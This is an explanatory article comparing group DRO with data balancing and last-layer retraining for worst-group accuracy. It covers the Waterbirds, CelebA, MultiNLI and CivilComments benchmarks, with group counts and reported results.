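# Data balancing and last-layer retraining compared with group DRO for worst-group accuracy

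## Worst-group accuracy, group DRO and the four standard datasets

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train it for average accuracy, which can be high even when the classifier fails much of the time on one kind of input. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group, or part of the data, that it handles worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a training method that aims to raise worst-group accuracy by repeatedly shifting weight toward the labelled group in the training data with the highest current loss. From 2021 on, several research teams found that much simpler procedures come close to group DRO on the standard tests or beat it. Some discard data until all groups are the same size, and others retrain only the final layer of a network that has already been trained.

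Most of these failures come from spurious correlations, patterns that help predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from earlier research. Most pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also show flowers. Networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to the hospital that took the scan.

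### Waterbirds as the running example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds to study such failures in a controlled setting. They cut birds out of photographs from one existing collection and pasted them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

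The bird is the core feature because it determines the label, while the background is the spurious feature because it merely correlates with the label in the training data. A group consists of all examples that share a class label and an attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups. In the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the background predicts the wrong label.

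Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. The average loss does not take groups into account. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but would get every image in the two minority groups wrong.

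Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the test accuracies on the separate groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct test examples in g ÷ all test examples in g)

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM until it fit every training image. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average can stay high because the rare groups contribute little to it. Images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier that gets 40% of them wrong loses about half a point of average accuracy.

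In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half of each class appears on each background. (A validation set is held-out data for choosing settings such as the learning rate.) Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable measurement. When they report average accuracy, they therefore weight each group by its share of the training data. They also warn that a validation set in a real application would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. As a result of the balancing, the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set, which matters for any method that trains on validation data.

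Landbirds are the larger class, with 3,498 images on land and 184 on water, and waterbirds are the smaller, with 1,057 on water and 56 on land. Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, as do the composition tables in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) and *ExMap* (2024). Two influential papers, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) and one by Kirichenko and colleagues, swap the class names and list the 56 images as landbirds on water. Their group sizes are correct, so the error affects only which bird is identified as rare.

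### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), whose face database has more than eight million attribute labels. In worst-group tests, the class is hair color (blond or not) and the attribute is gender. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so being male predicts "not blond" with near certainty, while being female is much less informative about hair color. The imbalance is almost entirely within the blond class, the smaller of the two. People who are not blond are split nearly equally between men and women, and blond men are the only rare group.

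MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers tended to use negation when writing contradictions, so Sagawa and colleagues used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the attribute. Combined with the three classes, this gives six groups. About three quarters of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word, which makes this a milder spurious correlation than the background in Waterbirds. The three classes are almost equal in size, so balancing them has almost no effect.

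The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the comments, along with crowd workers' annotations of the identities they mention. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets in which test data differ from training data, turned them into a standard benchmark with training and test comments from different articles. The benchmark tracks eight identities: male, female, LGBT, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Of the toxic comments, 58% mention at least one of these identities, compared with 38% of the harmless ones, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

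Researchers use two versions of CivilComments. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the official evaluation as dividing the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups over about 450,000 comments. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The coarse version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities and whether it is toxic, which makes four groups that do not overlap. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not directly comparable, because each is a minimum over a different set of groups.

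*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the composition of all four datasets, using the coarse version of CivilComments. The class sizes below are sums of the paper's group counts.

| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Training examples in group | Training examples in class | Test examples in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 3,682 | 2,225 |
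| Waterbirds | landbird | water background | 184 | 3,682 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land background | 56 | 1,113 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 1,113 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 138,503 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond | male | 66,874 | 138,503 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond | female | 22,880 | 24,267 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond | male | 1,387 | 24,267 | 180 |
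| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 68,656 | 34,597 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 68,656 | 6,655 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 68,897 | 40,496 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 68,897 | 886 |
| MultiNLI | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 68,622 | 39,930 |
| MultiNLI | neither | negation | 1,992 | 68,622 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 238,523 | 74,780 |
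| CivilComments | non-toxic | identity | 90,337 | 238,523 | 43,778 |
| CivilComments | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 30,515 | 6,455 |
| CivilComments | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 30,515 | 8,769 |

The counts in the last column limit how finely these tests can rank methods. CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set, so a single photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a point. Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of their best worst-group result at 2.3 points on CelebA and 1.1 points on Waterbirds, so a lead of one or two points on CelebA is by itself weak evidence that one method is better. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds also has some wrong labels, and that researchers by convention report results on the uncorrected version.

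The datasets are old for machine learning but still in use. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) tests its method on Waterbirds, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares methods, including group DRO, on the 16-group version of CivilComments.

### How group DRO works

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss over the training examples of group g. ERM minimizes a mixture of these group losses in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO minimizes the largest of them:

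minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

The objective is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set of possible test distributions. If the set is very broad, it includes distributions that won't occur in practice, and the model is trained to handle those too. Sagawa and colleagues restrict the set to mixtures of the known groups, in any proportions. This uses prior knowledge about which correlation is likely to fail at test time, but it requires a group label for every training example. The classifier does not use group labels at test time.

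Jumping back and forth between groups, always training on the single worst one, makes for unstable training. The algorithm therefore uses an equivalent form with a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are at least zero and sum to one:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(θ)

For fixed losses the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group, so the two forms have the same value. The weights can now move gradually. One round of training has these steps:

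1. Draw examples from the groups, choosing each group with equal probability, and compute the loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size that sets how fast the weights react.
3. Divide all weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the network parameters by a gradient step on the weighted loss, θ ← θ − η_θ × Σ q_g × ∇L_g(θ), where ∇L_g is the direction in which the loss of group g rises fastest and η_θ is the learning rate.

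In the formal statement of the algorithm each round draws one example from one group. In practice Sagawa and colleagues used small batches of examples. Suppose such a batch covers all four Waterbirds groups, the weights start out equal, and η is 0.1. With invented losses, one update looks like this:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight | Weight under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
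| Landbirds on land | 0.10 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.237 | 0.730 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 0.250 | 1.062 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.50 | 0.250 | 1.162 | 0.272 | 0.012 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.30 | 0.250 | 1.030 | 0.242 | 0.220 |

The gradient step then uses the new weights. Each update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same for 30 rounds, waterbirds on land would have about 90% of the weight. In real training, the loss of a heavily weighted group tends to fall, and weight shifts to whichever group now has the highest loss.

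The last two columns also show that most of the rare group's weight after this update comes from starting with equal group weights. Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight under ERM and 27.2% after the update, but they already had 25% before it. Any method that balances the groups would give them the same 25%. Group DRO then adjusts the weights by a small or large amount, depending on how uneven the losses remain.

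Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so this guarantee does not cover the uses described below. The time per epoch (one pass through the training data) differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

### The 2019 results and the need for regularization

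Sagawa and colleagues obtained the original group DRO results in 2019 by fine-tuning two pretrained networks that were standard at the time, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

In their first experiments, with the usual settings and long training, ERM reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst group of each dataset, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO did little better, with 41.1% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, so the average loss that ERM minimizes and the maximum group loss that group DRO minimizes are both near zero, and group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritize. The poor test accuracy comes from the generalization gap, the drop in accuracy from training to test data, which is much wider for the rare groups.

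On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, against 60.0% for ERM, a difference far outside sampling error. This does not fit well with Sagawa and colleagues' summary of their results, which is that group DRO brings no improvement when the network fits all its training data. The objective can evidently affect the path of training even when both methods reach perfect training accuracy.

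Regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, gave group DRO a large advantage over ERM in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. One such measure was strong weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues raised to 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Neither method could then fit all the training data, and they differed in which examples they got wrong. ERM did badly on the rare groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, while group DRO kept 97.5% in training and reached 84.6% in testing. On CelebA, the test figures were 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

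The other measure was early stopping, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. Worst-group test accuracy under group DRO was then 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, against 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% for ERM. Average accuracy was about one to three points lower than with ERM. Regularization alone made ERM worse on both image datasets, so it cannot fully explain the gains there. The gains appeared when regularization kept the training losses away from zero and the objective, or the weighting inside it, protected the small groups.

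Because small groups overfit more, Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, their best choice on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and the 3,498 landbirds on land an extra 0.03, so training pushes the small group's loss lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by about three points.

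Group DRO did not need perfect group labels. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, creating 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

### Subsampling, upsampling and upweighting

The simple rivals of group DRO all change how much each class or group counts, and they fix the change before training starts.

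Subsampling randomly discards examples once, until every class or group is the same size as the smallest. Group subsampling on Waterbirds leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. On CelebA it leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images. Class subsampling keeps 2,226 Waterbirds images, 1,113 from each class.

Upsampling keeps all the data and changes how often training draws each example. Each draw picks a class or group with equal probability, then an example within it. With group upsampling on Waterbirds, training draws each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

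Upweighting keeps the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on examples from small classes or groups. On Waterbirds, class upweighting multiplies the loss on every waterbird by 3.31, the ratio of the larger class size to the smaller. Averaged over the random draws, upsampling gives the same objective as upweighting. The term "reweighting" covers both.

Each operation can balance classes or groups. Group balancing needs an attribute label for every training example, while class balancing needs only the class labels already used to train the classifier.

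The names for these methods vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use SUBY and SUBG for subsampling by class and by group, and RWY and RWG for "reweighting", by which they mean upsampling through changed sampling probabilities. LaBonte and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting", and other researchers call it "downsampling". Sagawa and colleagues call one of their baselines "upweighting" but implement it by sampling every group with equal probability.

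That baseline already posed the question that later studies took up. Sagawa and colleagues tuned weight decay and stopping time for all three methods and measured worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | ERM | Group upsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, sampling the groups equally achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the group adjustment, though Sagawa and colleagues limited the search over it to keep the comparison fair. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group, and scored almost 13 points below group DRO.

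Sagawa and colleagues also showed that fixed weights can in principle replace group DRO for convex losses, because the group DRO solution always minimizes the weighted loss for some set of weights. For non-convex losses, they gave a counterexample with two data points, in which group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of weights gives 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size, as the balancing methods do, is a rule of thumb that may not give weights close to the right ones.

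The first CivilComments results in *WILDS* also leave it unclear how much of group DRO's gain came from its objective. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it scored below ERM on the other nine datasets. Most of those test a classifier on hospitals, regions or users absent from its training data. CORAL and IRM, which have quite different objectives, reached 65.6% and 66.3% on CivilComments. *WILDS* attributes their gains to an implementation detail that caused comments from the minority group to be sampled more often.

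A simple method that matched group DRO would save computing time and tuning. If it balanced only the classes, it would also remove the need to label an attribute for every training example. The explanation for the gains would also change, from the worst-group objective to something both methods share, such as balanced data.

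## Balancing the training data: the 2021 comparison with group DRO

In 2021 Idrissi and colleagues tuned group DRO and the simple balancing methods in the same way on all four datasets. Group subsampling, which discards most of the training data, reached an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. Group subsampling scored higher on Waterbirds and CivilComments and lower on CelebA and MultiNLI. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, because on the other three datasets group subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

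### The seven methods

The comparison covers ERM, group DRO, subsampling and upsampling by class, subsampling and upsampling by group, and Just Train Twice (JTT). Only group DRO and the two group-balancing methods train with attribute labels.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, designed JTT to find the rare groups without labels for them. It has three steps:

1. Train a first network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
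2. Collect the training examples that this network gets wrong (the error set).
3. Train a second network with ERM on data that contain every example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

An early-stopped network tends to rely on the spurious feature, so its mistakes should fall mostly on the groups where that feature misleads. This worked well on Waterbirds, where the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. The error set was much less selective on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set and 1.0% of the training data.

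JTT's worst-group accuracy in the original experiments was 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues calculated that it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average.

Part of this gain seems to come from balancing the classes. Waterbirds on water appeared in the error set at 2.4 times their normal rate, even though the background predicts their label correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are the smaller class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed (86.0%). JTT's performance therefore depends on how much weight each group gets in training, which class upsampling also changes, without needing a first network.

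### Design of the comparison

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the image datasets and a pretrained BERT for the text datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, training with each one five times, for 7,000 runs in total. Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. They chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even the methods that train without attribute labels needed them for this choice.

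The equal budget covered a smaller share of the possible settings for JTT than for methods with fewer hyperparameters. On the image datasets, the search included three learning rates, five strengths of weight decay and seven batch sizes, or 105 combinations, and 50 draws cover a good part of them. JTT adds T and λ, which raises the number to 1,890, so 50 draws cover less than 3%. A larger search might have improved JTT's scores. Group DRO also has an extra setting, the step size η, but Idrissi and colleagues fixed it at 0.1.

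### Results

Worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | no | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
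| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Idrissi and colleagues tested for significant differences at the 5% level, separately among the three methods that train with attribute labels and among the four that do not. They report that the methods perform similarly, with two exceptions: group DRO is better than the two group-balancing methods on MultiNLI, and class subsampling is worse on CivilComments than the other methods that train without attribute labels. Group subsampling scores 2.0 points higher than group DRO on Waterbirds, 1.9 higher on CivilComments and 1.3 lower on CelebA, but none of these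 differences is significant.

With five runs each, and a standard deviation of 3.4 points for group DRO on Waterbirds, the test could easily miss a real difference of two points, so it doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. On MultiNLI, class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, which makes it almost the same procedure as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Gaps of that size can evidently come from the random search and from variation between runs.

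ERM scored over 20 points higher on Waterbirds and over 30 points higher on CelebA than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, which left a smaller gap for the other methods to close. The best balancing method beat ERM by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, 5.9 on CelebA and 10.7 on CivilComments.

Among the methods that train without attribute labels, class upsampling has the highest average, 2.1 points above JTT, but it is sensitive to its settings. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% across its five best combinations. For the three methods that train with attribute labels, that range was at most 2.7 points on any dataset.

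Class subsampling came last, below even ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that random discarding may remove the few examples of the worst group, but it cannot remove any from the rarest groups in the image datasets, because class subsampling discards only from the larger class and these groups belong to the smaller one. All 56 waterbirds on land and all 1,387 blond men therefore stay in. The other rare Waterbirds group does shrink, from 184 landbirds on water to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues later found that whether class subsampling helps depends on the dataset's group structure.

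### How much data group subsampling keeps

The group sizes determine how many examples remain after subsampling:

| Dataset | Training examples | Left after class subsampling | Left after group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 (46%) | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 (30%) | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 (99.9%) | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments, coarse groups | 269,038 | 61,030 (23%) | 50,924 (19%) |

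On three of the four datasets, group subsampling discards about 95% or more of the training data. On Waterbirds, it trains on the remaining 224 images and gets the highest score of the seven methods.

Less data also means shorter epochs. Idrissi and colleagues measured 5 minutes per epoch for group subsampling and 39 for group DRO. The table below gives the times for all seven methods and the change in average worst-group accuracy, in points, for two ablations (repeats of the experiment with one ingredient removed).

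| Method | Best average | Selection without attribute labels | Without regularization | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | −15.6 | −9.4 | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1 | −19.7 | −9.9 | 74 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | −13.1 | −6.5 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | −24.4 | −8.5 | 19 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | −17.2 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | −10.4 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | −14.9 | −10.3 | 39 |

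An epoch of group subsampling is one pass through the examples left after subsampling, so minutes per epoch do not measure how much training the final model needed. On Waterbirds, the best group-subsampling models trained for 175 epochs on average and the best group DRO models for 6, so group subsampling processed more images, about 39,000 against 29,000. It processed far fewer examples on the other datasets: about 45,000 images against 2.5 million on CelebA, 51,000 sentence pairs against 1.1 million on MultiNLI, and 163,000 comments against 1.1 million on CivilComments. Tuning takes less computation with group subsampling on every dataset, because each trial run goes through the full number of epochs, whichever one turns out best.

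### The two ablations

In the first ablation, Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, as a developer without any attribute labels might do. Worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6% for group DRO and by 10.4 points to 68.4% for group subsampling. The loss is much smaller when attribute labels are missing only from training, where class upsampling is only 4.3 points below group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the labels matter most for selecting a model. Liu and colleagues had found the same with JTT, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when they tuned it with only 119 labelled validation images, so not many labels are necessary. A developer with no attribute labels can also use a better rule than average accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang,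 Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Across six datasets, stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when stopping at peak average accuracy. On CelebA the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. Much of the loss in the ablation of Idrissi and colleagues may therefore come from the selection rule, and less from the missing labels.

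The second ablation removed regularization. Group subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO 10.3 and group upsampling 12.0. That left group subsampling at 77.3%, seven points above group DRO and eleven above group upsampling. The search grid had no weight decay below the ResNet-50 default of 0.0001, so the runs "without regularization" probably still used a little weight decay.

The best settings found in the search are consistent with this result. On Waterbirds, the best group-upsampling models used a weight decay of 1 and were stopped after three epochs, whereas the best group-subsampling models used a weight decay of 0.01 and were trained for 175 epochs. Over longer training, the worst-group accuracy of upsampling and group DRO peaked early and then declined, while that of group subsampling stayed stable. A known reason applies to linear classifiers. Without regularization, reweighting examples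 does not change the classifier that training eventually reaches, but removing examples can.

Idrissi and colleagues advise trying subsampling first. They must mean group subsampling, since they warn against subsampling to balance classes. On three of these datasets, group subsampling gives a developer with attribute labels and limited compute most of group DRO's accuracy, with less risk from a poor choice of weight decay or stopping time.

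### Why group DRO wins on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 69.6% for group upsampling, the next best method, and 68.9% for group subsampling. An earlier study by Sagawa and colleagues had found an even larger gap between group DRO and group upsampling.

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the mild spurious correlation in this dataset. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway to do well. Balancing removes the correlation completely but loses data. Subsampling discards most of the pairs, and upsampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the network has not yet seen all the examples of the large groups. Removing a mild correlation helps only a little, and the loss of data cancels that benefit. Group DRO can adjust its weights, so it handles a mild correlation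 more flexibly.

As an illustration, they show one sentence pair, which they call cherry-picked. In the first sentence, the narrator examines some coffee cups, remembering who had brought the coffee. In the second, the narrator has forgotten. The group DRO network correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, relying on the word "remembering", while the networks trained with group subsampling and group upsampling did not. One selected example cannot show why the scores differ across a whole dataset.

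The evidence supports the premise of the explanation. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when class and attribute are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The group sizes give values of about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. They class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, meaning that one attribute value is rare, rather than spurious correlation. In their experiments, balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and 0 points on those dominated by attribute imbalance.

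The part about lost data is much weaker. Idrissi and colleagues give a formula for how many different examples a network has seen under upsampling. After k random draws from a group of N examples, the expected number is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ)

The best group-upsampling models on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs. By this formula, they had trained on about 126,000 of the 191,504 training pairs without a negation word, or two thirds. Group subsampling kept 4,563 of those pairs. Upsampling therefore used over 27 times as many of them but scored only 0.7 points higher. If lost data were limiting both methods, the gap should have been much larger.

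Idrissi and colleagues also overstate how similar early-stopped upsampling is to subsampling. They write that the best group-upsampling model on CelebA stops after three epochs and has seen only 44% of the majority examples. The formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. In their table of best settings, the average stopping point is 6.2 epochs, which gives about 97%.

Sagawa and colleagues had offered another explanation: some groups are easier to fit than others, so equal weights do not produce equally low losses. Liu and colleagues measured an ERM network's accuracy on each MultiNLI group, and their results support this. The last two columns show each group's share of training under ERM and under group balancing.

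| MultiNLI group | ERM test accuracy (%) | Share under ERM (%) | Share under group balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, negation | 67.9 | 1.0 | 16.7 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 77.0 | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| Entailment, negation | 80.4 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Neither, no negation | 81.8 | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| Entailment, no negation | 86.1 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Contradiction, negation | 94.5 | 5.4 | 16.7 |

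On MultiNLI, contradictions without a negation word are the second-hardest group for ERM and also one of the largest, so group balancing cuts their share by 40%. It triples the share of contradictions with a negation word, which are by far the easiest group. On Waterbirds, the smaller the group, the harder it is. In the same experiments by Liu and colleagues, ERM scored 72.6% on the smallest group, 73.3% on the next smallest, then 96.3%, and 99.3% on the largest. Giving more weight to small groups therefore gives more weight to hard ones. On MultiNLI, a large group can be hard and a smaller one easy, and group DRO weights groups by their losses rather than their sizes.

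A more recent method shows what unequal weights can do. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learn a separate weight for every training example. They first train a network with ERM on about 90% of the training data and freeze everything except its last layer. Then they repeat a cycle:

1. Fit the last layer to the remaining 10% of the training data, using the current weights.
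2. Measure the loss of each group on a separate set with attribute labels, which is half of the usual validation set.
3. Estimate, for each weighted example, how a slightly larger weight would change those group losses, with most emphasis on the groups that are doing badly.
4. Raise the weights of the examples that help and lower the others.

This method reached 78.5% on MultiNLI, about the same as group DRO. For the best models, the total weight differed between groups on all four datasets, and the weights also varied widely within groups. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the estimate in the third step with a cruder one that ignores the curvature of the loss, the score dropped to 74.7%, so the choice of weights matters.

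But equal weights explain at most part of the gap. Qiao and colleagues also list a score of 74.7% for deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues that retrains only the last layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. DFR keeps the groups equal and still beats group upsampling by five points, so part of group upsampling's shortfall must have another cause, perhaps that it trains the whole network on data in which a few rare pairs recur many times. The method of Qiao and colleagues scores 3.8 points higher than DFR, but the two methods fit the last layer to different data, so this difference is only a rough measure of what unequal weights add.

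Together, these results suggest that balancing fails on MultiNLI because group size is a bad guide to difficulty there. A lack of data explains them poorly. Training a network with fixed group weights copied from a finished group DRO run would test this directly. If the network matched group DRO, the choice of weights would be the whole explanation. Otherwise, the continual adjustment of the weights during training would matter too.

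Group DRO also needs attribute labels to outperform ERM on MultiNLI. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, group DRO using only the three class labels scored 64.1%, slightly below ERM at 66.4%.

### Two readings of the overall result

Idrissi and colleagues give two possible explanations for the success of group subsampling. The benchmarks may be too easy, since a small sample is enough to solve them, or reweighting methods may fail to make good use of all the data.

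Waterbirds fits the first reading best. A network pretrained on ImageNet needs only 224 more images to reach 89.1% on the worst group, and well-tuned ERM reaches 85.5% without any balancing, which leaves little room to tell better methods apart. MultiNLI does not fit this reading, because group subsampling stays below 70% while group DRO, trained on the full training set, scores nine points higher. The discarded pairs evidently contain useful information.

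The comparison between group subsampling and group upsampling supports the second reading. Upsampling also uses the examples that subsampling discards, yet it scored lower on both image datasets and led by only 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 0.2 on CivilComments. These differences are small, but without regularization upsampling falls eleven points behind. The extra data is less useful than its quantity suggests, because upsampling can exploit it only with strong weight decay or well-timed early stopping. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) gives a theoretical account of why discarding data helps linear classifiers, based on the tails of the data distribution.

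The two readings are compatible, and each seems right for some of the datasets. Idrissi and colleagues also use the result to question the common advice to collect more data when a classifier does badly on its worst group. Their experiments support the narrower point that more examples from groups that are already large may add little. None of the seven methods was trained on additional examples from the rare groups, which a developer who knew about the problem would try to collect.

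## Why discarding data can work better than reweighting it

Group subsampling and group upsampling both give every group the same share of training, but they can produce different classifiers once a model fits every training example. From then on, the examples closest to the decision boundary determine where the boundary ends up. Discarding examples changes which ones are closest, but reweighting does not.

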